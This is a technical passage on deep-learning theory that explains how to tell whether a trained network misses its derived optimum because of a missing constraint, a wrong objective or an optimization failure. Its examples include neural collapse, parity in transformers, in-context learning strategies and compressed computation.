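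A network's training loss can stay nearly constant while its internal structure changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 31. They ran the experiment twenty times, each with a new initialization and a new selection of training examples, and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this window, the network in every run classified all its training examples correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Yet accuracy on held-out examples rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of variation in the hidden units that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

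The gap in training loss was roughly the same at both ends of this window, but the networks at the two ends performed very differently on new examples. Anyone reporting "no loss gap" should therefore specify which loss they mean. The training method was also unusual in taking steps of a fixed length however small the gradient was. This lets the weights keep moving while the loss is flat, so the effect may be weaker under standard methods.

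The difference between 0.12 and 0.4 is not yet a mismatch, because nobody has derived 0.4 for the kind of network Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained. The 0.4 is the score they note their measure would give to a solution that earlier researchers derived, the one that separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin. That derivation is for networks whose hidden units square their inputs, but Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero.

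### When the network beats the derived optimum

Sometimes the trained network has a lower loss than the derived optimum. If the difference is reliable, the optimality model is wrong, because no solution can have a lower loss than the true optimum. The researcher may have made an algebra mistake, considered too few solutions, or assumed that the network lacked information it could use. For example, a researcher who believes that a cap of 0.949 limits both weights will predict a loss of at least 0.005. If the network reaches 0.001, the cap did not apply.

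The researcher may also have derived the optimum for one loss and measured another. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet use as their benchmark the function that minimizes the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution of examples. Many networks can achieve a lower loss than this function on a finite training set, though none can achieve a lower expected loss. Suppose the targets are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best constant prediction is 0, with an expected squared error of 1. If a model instead learns to predict the average of ten training targets, its squared error will typically be about 0.9 on those ten examples, because it has fitted some of their noise, and about 1.1 on new ones.

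A researcher who derived the optimum from the full distribution should compare it with the network on fresh examples, scoring both on the same ones so that an easy batch does not favour either. If the network scores better than the derived optimum by more than the sampling error, the derivation or the stated objective is wrong, and the researcher should correct it before looking for flaws in training.

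### Splitting the excess loss

When the network does worse than the benchmark, Bottou and Bousquet divide its excess expected loss into the three errors introduced earlier, calling the statistical part estimation error. They compare four functions in order: the benchmark, the best function in the chosen model family, the function in that family with the lowest training loss, and the function that training returns, whose training loss may exceed that minimum by up to a tolerance, ρ. Each error is the difference in expected loss between one function and the next.

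In the two-weight network, for example, the benchmark slope and the average of x² are again both 1, so a slope of s has an excess loss of ½(s − 1)². Suppose the training targets now contain noise, a cap limits the slope to 0.95, the best slope on the noisy sample is 0.92, and training stops at 0.9.

| Part of the excess | Slopes compared | Size | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 1 and 0.95 | 0.00125 | Missing constraint |
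| Estimation error | 0.95 and 0.92 | 0.00195 | Wrong objective: training minimized the sample loss |
| Optimization error | 0.92 and 0.9 | 0.00180 | Optimization failure |

The parts add up to 0.005, the same loss gap that a single cause produced in the earlier examples, but here each cause accounts for less than half of it. Bottou and Bousquet define each part as an average over possible training sets, so a researcher with one network can only estimate the parts.

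Optimization error can be negative. If there is no cap and the best slope on the sample is 1.1, a run that stops at a slope of 1 has not minimized its training loss, but its expected loss is lower than that of a run that continues to 1.1. Its optimization error is −0.005. The way to classify weight decay also depends on how the researcher sets up the problem. Bottou and Bousquet note in a footnote that a penalty on complexity can stand in for a limit on the family of functions, in which case its effect counts as approximation error.

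They also explain why a very large training run should have some optimization error. When computing time is scarcer than data, it can be better to process more examples than to minimize the loss precisely on fewer. Their formal results are for models that are linear in their weights, so the exact rates do not carry over to neural networks, but the same trade-off applies. A small loss gap in a large model may therefore reflect a sensible decision about when to stop training.

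Because the split covers only the loss, the researcher has to look for structural gaps separately.

### One optimum, several mechanisms

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) proves that the same optimal classifier can have very different internals. It studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and usually classify it from an additional class token. To see what such a network has detected in each patch, researchers often apply the final classification step to the patches. The resulting map is aligned if the patches showing the object score higher for its class than the background does, inverted if they score lower, and unexplainable if the scores are about equal.

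The proof uses a toy task in which an image is a row of numbers, one from an object and the rest from background noise. Schaffer and colleagues derive the best possible classifier for this task, then construct weights that make a one-layer transformer compute it exactly. A number α sets the size and sign of what the attention step adds. The network gives identical outputs for every positive α and every α of −1 or below, because other weights compensate. On average, the map is aligned when α is positive and inverted when α is −1 or below. As α becomes very large in either direction, the difference between object and background disappears.

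These are three patterns in what a researcher can decode from the patches, not three separate algorithms. Someone who predicted an aligned map would still record a structural gap if an optimal network showed one of the other patterns. The theorem does not predict which pattern training will produce. In experiments with small vision transformers, Schaffer and colleagues found that different seeds could produce different patterns on the same data. The patterns also vary among full-sized classifiers. A standard model gave aligned maps for 98.4% of images, but the same architecture gave them for only 6.4% when trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Nearly all the classifiers in the comparison were more than 88% accurate.

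Modular addition is an older and more disputed example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms for it. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, so that 10 + 3 gives 1 on a 12-hour clock. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both give 4, and their midpoints lie towards 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Finding the right line requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

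The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. They also found that small changes in settings or initialization could switch a network between the pizza and clock algorithms. Even when the two kinds of network give the same answers, their training losses can differ, because a pizza network is less confident about numbers that are far apart on its circles.

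This case also shows why a rough fit is not enough. In a network whose attention was held constant, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The formulas differ by a single factor, so the wrong one still fits fairly well, and a researcher who had only the clock formula might have considered 75% a success.

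Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza networks really differ. They examined hundreds of trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention, which were expected to be clocks, had nearly the same first-layer geometry as the pizzas. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as a pizza network does. They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Networks of a different design, which received the two numbers side by side, arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring. They consider the disc a flattened version of the torus.

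Their comparison also depends on a tolerance. By their distance measure, networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention were about 0.02 apart, while both were about 0.10 to 0.12 from a simpler network without attention. All of these differences were statistically significant, because with hundreds of networks even tiny differences are detectable. Calling the two kinds of attention network the same therefore means judging that 0.02 is small enough to ignore.

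The answer also depends on how abstractly the researcher describes the mechanism. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. At that level the two do not differ in structure, even if their individual units behave differently. A researcher who predicts a mechanism should therefore state both the level of description and the tolerance in advance.

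## Checking whether training fell short

A mismatch that remains after these checks may mean only that training missed a better solution. To find out, a researcher can set the network's weights by hand to the derived optimum and start training from there. If the network stays at the optimum but never reaches it from a random start, optimization probably failed. If it moves to weights with a lower training loss, the stated objective was wrong.

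### Starting a run at the derived optimum

The researcher needs weights that implement the derived optimum in the exact architecture that was trained. If no such weights exist, the optimality model is missing a constraint. If they exist, the researcher builds a network with them by hand and compares its loss with the trained network's on the same examples. If the hand-built network has a higher loss, it cannot be the optimum. If the losses are equal, the networks differ only in structure, and training did not fall short as measured by the loss.

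In the two-weight network, this test separates the three causes of a slope of 0.9. If the original run stopped too early, a new run started at (1, 1) will stay there. With a weight decay of 0.1, the weights shrink from (1, 1) to (0.949, 0.949), which raises the stated loss but lowers the sum of loss and penalty. With a cap of 0.949, the researcher cannot set the weights to (1, 1).

If training leaves the hand-built weights unchanged, that is weak evidence by itself, because a run that starts at exactly a = b = 0 never moves either. The researcher should therefore add random noise to the hand-built weights and repeat the run with increasing amounts of noise. Almost any displacement from (0, 0) grows, whereas a run that starts near (1, 1) returns to a slope of 1, though it may end at a different pair of weights. For example, gradient flow from (1.1, 0.9) ends at about (1.10, 0.91). The largest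 noise from which training still recovers roughly indicates the size of the optimum's basin, the region of starting weights that lead to it.

A network can also move away from a true optimum because the learning rate is too high. At any pair with ab = 1, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b², and gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/(a² + b²). Above this limit, small errors grow. The limit is 1 at (1, 1) but only about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Repeating the run with a lower learning rate tests for this problem.

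| Test | Outcome | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Build the optimum by hand | No weights produce it | Missing constraint |
| Compare losses | The trained network does better | Wrong derivation or wrong objective |
| Start at the optimum | The network stays, but random starts never arrive | Optimization failure |
| Start at the optimum | The network leaves and the stated loss rises | Training favours something the objective omits, or the steps are too large |
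| Start at the optimum | The network leaves and the stated loss falls | The derived optimum was not optimal |
| Add noise to the start | Only small noise is tolerated | Optimization failure with a small basin |
| Train longer | The gap closes | Training stopped too early |
| Lower the learning rate | The gap closes | The steps were too large |
| Widen the network | The gap closes | Narrow networks start badly, or lacked room for the optimum |

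The last row could mean either that training fell short or that the derivation missed a constraint, because widening a network also enlarges the set of solutions it can represent. Only a hand-built solution in the narrow network can rule out a missing constraint.

### Narrow networks and bad starts

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) applies most of this procedure to filling in a shape from its outline, one row of 128 pixels at a time. A pixel lies inside the shape if the row contains an odd number of outline pixels up to that point. For two bits u and v, the sum max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u) is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and a ReLU unit can compute each term. Applying this sum to pairs of pixels, then to pairs of results, reduces 128 values to one in seven rounds. A network of width 2 is large enough to do this.

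Networks narrower than 8 never learned this solution from a random start, even after heavy tuning of the training settings. They reached it only when training began at the hand-built weights plus noise with a standard deviation below 0.1, about a tenth of the size of the 1s and −1s in the formula. This was an optimization failure, since the narrow networks could represent the solution and training reached it when started close by. At width 8 or more, training found the solution from a random start. Such a network, trained on rows with ten outline pixels, had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty.

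A larger network did not always help. When Courtois and colleagues enlarged one layer's window, training failed at every width. When they added many more layers, training produced a different solution, whose error rose from about 10⁻⁴ on rows with four outline pixels to 10⁻² on rows with twenty. They concluded that a network does not generally find the optimal solution without heavy guidance, although the wider networks needed no guidance.

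A smaller problem makes it easier to see why width helps. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, trained two-layer networks on XOR, where the network must determine whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, match. Each network had k ReLU units that added to the output and k that subtracted from it. A network with k = 2 can represent XOR, but they proved that, with probability at least 0.75, gradient descent from a random start ends with at least one of the four possible inputs misclassified.

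The 0.75 comes from the starting directions of the units. The adding units have to cover the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which point in opposite directions, and each unit initially responds to only one of them. Two random units cover both inputs half the time. The subtracting units must likewise cover the other two inputs, so all four inputs are covered only a quarter of the time. Longer training does not fix an input that starts uncovered, because a ReLU unit receives no gradient from an input it does not respond to.

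By the same reasoning, the chance of a bad start is 1 − (1 − 2^(1−k))², which is 44% for k = 3, 12% for k = 5 and 0.4% for k = 10. Training may still fail when the inputs are covered, but Brutzkus and Globerson proved that it succeeds with probability at least 99.7% when k is above 16. Their experiments with k = 2 and k = 50 agreed with the theory.

Making a network wider does not always fix this kind of failure. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on noisy data from a linear rule with five inputs. With small training sets, the networks fitted every example, including the noise. Beyond about 3,000 examples, they ended close to the ordinary least-squares fit instead, even though weights that fit every example still existed. When the starting weights are very small, the units turn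 towards a few shared directions before they grow, so a very wide network behaves like a narrow one. The theory holds for any width, and in experiments a smaller learning rate did not remove the effect.

Judged by training loss, this is an optimization failure. But fitting the noise would have worsened predictions on new examples, and the networks' test loss was close to the lowest possible. A researcher who derived the optimum from the full distribution of examples would find almost no mismatch. In the excess-loss split described earlier, the optimization error would be negative.

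### Parity in transformers

Transformers have trouble with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. Early theory suggested a missing constraint. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts that Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer cannot compute parity if it has a fixed number of layers and each attention head attends to a single position. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak showed that a transformer with ordinary attention can compute parity if it uses layer normalization, which rescales the values at each position to a standard spread. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, but trained transformers still failed to find it on long inputs.

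Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced this to the shape of the loss. Flipping any bit changes the parity of a string, and a transformer that reproduces this sensitivity has to sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. The minimum gets steeper as the strings get longer. They found no significant change in steepness with length for majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, where flipping a single bit can change the answer only if the string is nearly balanced. If they are right, a hand-built parity transformer should tolerate less noise in its weights as its inputs get longer, and a researcher could test this directly.

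The difficulty depends on how the network has to compute parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that the minima are far less steep when the transformer writes out intermediate results. The shape-filling networks also learned a running parity over 128 positions. Their layers combined pixels in pairs, and their targets included the parity of every shorter stretch, which may have made the task easier.

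In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) measured the volume of weight space that each function occupies. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely computes a function with many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, even though its output depends only on that bit. The weights that implement either function therefore have zero volume. Majority has exponentially many such strings, and transformers learned it reliably in their experiments.

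Kövér and colleagues call functions without such strings provably unlearnable, but the volume result doesn't support a claim that strong. In the two-weight network, for example, the pairs with ab = 1 form a curve with zero area, so a random start almost never lands on it, yet training reaches it easily. For transformers, the evidence that training cannot make up for the start comes from experiments, in which the preference for insensitive functions persisted after training.

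This proof also assumes that layer normalization divides by the exact spread. In practice, engineers add a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that a transformer with this constant cannot recognize any non-constant function of bits by a fixed margin at every input length. An optimality model that requires parity at all lengths is therefore missing a constraint. But if a trained transformer fails at a length where a hand-built solution works, the cause is optimization.

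### Deep neural collapse

A wrong optimum and a failure of training are harder to tell apart in neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the phenomenon in 2020, in image classifiers that kept training well after they classified every training example correctly. In the final layer, the feature vectors of all examples from one class converge to the class mean. The class means spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights line up with them. Other researchers later found a similar arrangement in earlier layers and named it deep neural collapse.

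Theorists derived this arrangement from an optimality model called the deep unconstrained features model. In this model, most of the network can produce any features, so the only variables are the weights of the last L layers and the features entering them. The objective is the error on the labels plus a weight-decay penalty on each of these variables. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that deep neural collapse minimizes this objective when there are two classes.

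A year later, the same researchers showed in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) that the result does not extend to large numbers of classes. They constructed a solution with a lower loss than collapse for at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. Their summary, that collapse is not optimal beyond two layers or two classes, is slightly too broad, because they could not find anything better than collapse with three layers and six or fewer classes.

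The better solution has a lower rank, meaning it uses fewer independent directions. In their model, collapse puts the class means at right angles, so ten classes need ten directions. In deep networks, the penalty favors using fewer directions. If a signal passes through L layers with a total strength of s, the penalty is smallest when each layer has a strength of s^(1/L), which gives a penalty of (λ/2)L·s^(2/L). With two layers, the penalty for one direction of strength 4 is 4λ, the same as for four directions of strength 1. With four layers, the penalty for the single direction is still 4λ, but the total for the four weaker ones is 8λ.

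Súkeník and colleagues used fewer directions by having each class activate its own pair of them. Five directions can represent ten classes this way, because there are ten ways to choose two from five. The last ReLU layer then separates the classes again. It has one kind of unit for each pair, which responds only to classes that share neither direction with that pair. Each class therefore activates three of the ten kinds, in a combination unique to that class. In the proof, the researchers worked out the lowest loss for each arrangement as a function of its overall scale and compared the two minima.

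Gradient descent often found such solutions. In ten runs of the model with ten classes and four layers, the average loss was lower than any collapsed solution can reach, and the intermediate layers used five to eight directions. A few runs matched the hand-built structure. Image classifiers trained on photographs and handwritten digits also used fewer than ten directions under strong weight decay. A theorist who expected collapse would have found a mismatch here because the derived optimum was wrong. Part of the prediction was still correct, since examples of the same class converged to one point, which is provably optimal in the last layer.

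Whether collapse is optimal also depends on the loss and the architecture. With squared error, collapse is optimal for two layers. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes low probability on the correct class. Garrod and Keating (2024) proved in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* that, under this loss, collapse is not optimal for two linear layers and at least six classes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) claims that collapse is optimal for those two architectures, which add a layer's input to its output.

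### Why training often finds collapse anyway

In the experiments of Súkeník and colleagues, widening the network had the opposite effect from the one it had on XOR. Narrow networks usually found low-rank solutions, but as width grew, more networks ended in collapse, with a higher loss. Wide networks can also represent the low-rank solution, so the ones that collapsed fell short of the optimum. Weaker weight decay and smaller learning rates also made collapse more likely.

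Garrod and Keating attribute part of this to the shape of the loss around collapse. With weak regularization, the loss has zero gradient at some collapsed solutions and does not curve downwards in any direction there, so a run that starts at one may stay there. Such a network could pass the start-at-the-optimum test even though a better solution exists, so the researcher also has to compare losses.

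They explain the effect of width by arguing that many more settings of the weights produce collapse than produce an output of lower rank. They compared the dimension of the set of weights that gives the collapsed output with the dimension of the set that gives an output of rank r. With K classes, the ratio of the first to the second rises towards (K − 1)/r as width increases. For ten classes and an output of rank 5, the limit is 1.8.

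A random point is more likely to land near a set with more dimensions. In a cube with sides of length 1, for example, about 2% of points lie within 0.01 of a flat sheet through the middle, but only 0.03% lie within 0.01 of a straight line. Garrod and Keating also considered whether training favours collapse because the loss around it is flatter. They found that the flatness of the two kinds of solution differs only by a constant factor as regularization weakens. They call their account heuristic, since training does not pick weights at random, and low-rank solutions still appear when collapse has more dimensions.

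Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, followed the path of training without regularization. Even then, collapse is not the best solution in deep networks, because low-rank solutions produce larger outputs from weights of the same size. With ten classes and four layers, for example, a rank-5 solution that groups the classes in pairs produces outputs (9/5)², or 3.24, times as large as those of collapse. If the outputs were scaled to the same size, its smallest gap between the right class and a wrong one would be only 0.67 times as wide as that of collapse, but its larger outputs make the actual gap about 2.2 times as wide. The low-rank solution is therefore more confident but separates the classes less well, which Garrod and colleagues suggest may make it generalize worse.

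Depth pushes training towards low-rank solutions early on, because directions that are already strong grow faster. But Garrod and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network, random initialization steers early training towards collapse. The effect of width could therefore come from the initialization rather than from the number of solutions at the end of training. A researcher could compare the two explanations by keeping the width fixed and changing only the initialization. If only the number of solutions mattered, this change should make little difference.

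### Whether volume counts as a failure

When a wide network settles on collapse although a low-rank solution has a lower loss, training has failed to find the optimum, whatever the reason the network settled there. The number of weight settings that produce collapse explains only why the network ended there rather than in some other inferior solution. It is a non-adaptive cause of the evenly spread class means.

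The two diagnoses diverge as regularization weakens. The loss at the collapsed solution then approaches the lowest possible loss, so there is hardly any failure left to explain, but a researcher may still want to know why the class means are evenly spread. If several solutions are equally good, volume could determine which one training reaches, much as the starting point determined whether the two-weight network reached (1, 1) or (2.06, 0.49).

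The researcher could also count a preference for large volumes, along with other built-in preferences, as part of the effective objective. Collapse might then be optimal. To avoid the spandrels critique, the researcher would need separate evidence of the preference, and the start-at-the-optimum test can provide some. If training favours large volumes, a wide network placed at the low-rank solution should drift towards collapse under the noise of ordinary training. If the network stays there, volume or initialization affected only where training first arrived.

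The little evidence available favours the second possibility. Garrod and Keating cite a result by Wang and Jacot on linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a table. The noise of stochastic gradient descent could move these networks from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but not back. A lasting preference for the larger set of solutions would have pushed them towards higher rank, though classifiers may behave differently.

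## Checking whether the objective was wrong

If training moves a network away from the derived optimum and the stated loss rises, training is probably affected by something the researcher left out. The effective objective can differ from the written loss because of regularization, a finite training sample, a flaw in the training target or a built-in bias toward simple solutions. Researchers can test for each of these causes by changing a different part of the experiment.

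| Possible difference | Change to the experiment | Response if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization | Scale the penalty up and down, and remove it | The mismatch changes by the amount the theory predicts |
| Finite data | Train on more examples, or on new ones at every step | The mismatch shrinks as the sample grows |
| Flawed target | Vary the size of the suspected flaw, then correct it | The mismatch follows the flaw and ends with it |
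| Preference for simple solutions | Make one solution simpler without changing its loss | The network moves towards that solution |

In the two-weight network, the mismatch from weight decay depends on the strength of the penalty and does not shrink as the sample grows, whereas a mismatch from finite data does shrink. For example, if there is no weight decay and the target noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best slope on a sample will typically differ from the true slope by about 0.1 for 100 examples and about 0.01 for 10,000.

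A preference for simple solutions is the hardest of these to test, because it comes from the architecture and the learning rule together and no setting turns it off. The most detailed attempt to measure such a preference concerns in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its weights.

### Two predictors for one training set

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on a fixed set of D tasks, where D ranged from 4 to 4,096. They drew these tasks at random from a much wider distribution. Each training sequence gave the network some examples to learn from and something to predict, in one of three settings:

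- Balls and urns: a task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next ball.
- Linear regression: a task is a linear rule. The network sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input.
- Classification: a task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of several labelled items, then another noisy copy of one of them, and predicts its label.

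They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. Both work out how probable each task is, given the examples so far, and average the tasks' predictions using those probabilities as weights. The memorizing predictor, M, considers only the D training tasks:

M(next | context) = Σ p(task | context) × p(next | task), summed over the D training tasks.

The generalizing predictor, G, replaces the sum with an integral over the whole distribution the tasks came from, so it needs no list of training tasks. For the urns, G adds one to the count of each ball type and converts the counts to proportions. For regression, G is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For classification, G copies the labels of the most similar items in the context.

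Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, the rest blue. The network's input is red, red, blue. The first urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the second with probability 0.032, so M gives the first urn a weight of 72%. Its prediction for another red ball is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70. G does not use the two urns' proportions and predicts (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

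In the urn setting, every training sequence comes from one of the training urns, so no predictor can achieve a lower expected training loss than M. The same is true in regression, so M is the derived optimum in both settings. In classification, M ignores the context, so a predictor that combined memory with context could do slightly better.

The trained networks often behaved like G instead. With few tasks they soon matched M, and with many tasks they stayed close to G for the whole run. With intermediate numbers they started near G and moved towards M as training continued. Other researchers had named this pattern transient generalization. Networks near G had a higher training loss than M, but they did better on tasks outside the training set.

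### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern by treating training as a choice between M and G that a Bayesian learner makes under limits. They take this approach from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science. An ideal learner that had seen N training sequences would compare the two predictors by their log odds:

log odds of M over G = N × ΔL + ln(prior probability of M / prior probability of G)

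Here ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M. The first term grows with every sequence, so the ideal learner eventually prefers M whenever M has the lower loss.

Two assumptions adapt this formula to neural networks. The first is that a network learns less from each additional step. In many networks, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks roughly as A/N^α, where N now counts training steps. Summing this gap over a run gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α), the effective number of examples the network has learned from.

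The second assumption is that the prior favours simple predictors. Each predictor gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they compressed each predictor's code, together with any data it needs, and used the smallest resulting file. M has to store its D tasks, so its file grows with D, while G's stays the same size. The log odds become

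η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The predicted output is a weighted average of M and G, where M has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The two weights are equal when η is zero.

Dividing the formula by γN^(1−α) gives its effective objective, which is the loss plus a penalty of ln 2 × K^β/(γN^(1−α)). Like weight decay, this penalty moves the optimum away from the one derived from the loss alone. But the penalty shrinks as training continues, so G can have the lower effective objective early in a run and M can have it later.

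In the derivation, γ depends on the predictor's loss, so M and G should have different values of γ, but the final formula uses the same value for both.

### A switch in numbers

In this invented example, α and β are both 0.5 and γ is 1. G compresses to 10,000 bits, M compresses to 14,400 bits, and M's average loss is 0.1 lower than G's. The square roots of the two sizes are 100 and 120, so the complexity term is 0.693 × 20, or about 13.9. The loss term is 0.1 × √N.

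| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 14,400 | 12.0 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 19,200 | 13.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 76% |
| 40,000 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 99.8% |

The network's behaviour changes from almost pure generalization to almost pure memorization between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, even though the data and the loss function stay the same.

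Doubling the number of tasks adds 4,400 bits to M's list of tasks, which brings M's total size to 18,800 bits and the complexity term to 25.7. More tasks also cover the wider distribution better, so G's disadvantage shrinks, say from 0.1 to 0.08. The switch then comes at (25.7/0.08)², or about 103,000 steps, more than five times as late as before. A researcher who stopped both runs at 40,000 steps would find the network trained on fewer tasks memorizing and the other generalizing.

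This delay is the formula's main new prediction. In general, the switch comes at

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The algebra alone does not guarantee this, because the growth depends on the exponents and on how fast ΔL shrinks. To observe late switches in the urn setting, they trained networks on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and on 512 tasks for 10 million. The switching times did grow faster than linearly, but the last two switches came later than predicted. The formula implies that a network could keep generalizing for any practical length of training if ΔL became small enough.

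### Whether complexity explains the mismatch

Some objective will fit almost any behaviour, so adding a term to the objective after a prediction fails can hide the failure instead of explaining it. The more freely the researchers could adjust the complexity term, the less it explains.

They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, for each combination of setting, network width, context length and task dimension. Each combination involved 11 training runs, which they examined at many points during training. They used 80% of the resulting conditions for fitting and kept the rest for checking. An earlier method chose a separate weight between the predictors for every condition, which would often have required more than 900 numbers.

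Across 72 combinations, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs in regression. In classification it agreed with their outputs 92% of the time on average, and in the urn setting the average rank correlation was 0.97. The predicted weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' relative distance from the two predictors, although the formula had not been fitted to those distances. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the others, so success there mostly shows that the formula interpolates well between conditions.

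The complexity measure has weaker support. With the raw file sizes, the penalty was far too strong, and the fit became good only after the researchers let the exponent β vary. The best-fitting β also fell as the networks got wider. The researchers suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less, which is plausible, but they chose β to fit the networks' behaviour.

In three classification conditions, the formula failed even with a free β. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, although M and G had similar losses and similar file sizes. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied G's size by five in those three conditions only. They reported this openly and argued that copying a label from the context may be harder for a transformer than the length of the code suggests. That may be true, but they chose the larger size to fit the networks' behaviour, so it cannot explain that behaviour.

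The formula also does not explain runs that levelled off before reaching M. As N grows, the weight on M should approach 100% whenever M has the lower loss, but networks trained at a constant learning rate often stopped short of that. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes helped. In one regression experiment, this worked if the learning rate was first raised gradually over 500 steps, but not over 5,000. This sensitivity suggests an optimization failure in addition to any preference for simplicity.

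A rival explanation for the delay is that a network needs more steps to learn more tasks, regardless of the length of the program that lists them. Wurgaft and colleagues discuss earlier work by Nguyen and Reddy, who traced the change in a simplified classification task to competition between a memorizing and a generalizing solution during gradient descent. The two accounts could describe the same process at different levels, but they could also predict different results if the tasks became easier to compress.

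A researcher could test this by choosing urns whose proportions follow a short formula, while keeping D the same and ΔL similar. In the numerical example, reducing M's size from 14,400 to 12,100 bits would move the switch from 19,200 steps to about 4,800. If only the number of tasks mattered, the switch should hardly move. A negative result would need careful interpretation, because a compression program may find regularities that a transformer cannot use. The researcher should therefore choose the measure of complexity before running the test.

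The evidence so far suggests that the trade-off describes well how the switch depends on the number of tasks and the length of training. It is much less certain whether file size measures what training penalizes, and in three conditions, adjusting the complexity term accounted for the mismatch.

### A reward hidden in the training target

A flawed target can also make a network look more capable than it is. In interpretability research, superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Computation in superposition would mean that it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented the compressed computation model, a small network that seemed to do this. Its 50 ReLU neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time.

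The obvious solution without superposition gives 50 of the 100 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. An active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. Ignoring half of the inputs therefore gives an average of 1/12 per input, or about 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs roughly alike, which looked like evidence that individual neurons were handling more than one input.

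*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to an unintended term in the training target. The network had a side path that carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. This path represented each input as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlapped slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each input reached the output mixed with small amounts of the others. To produce the right total output, the neurons had to supply ReLU(x) plus a correction, Mx, where M is a fixed matrix of mixing coefficients.

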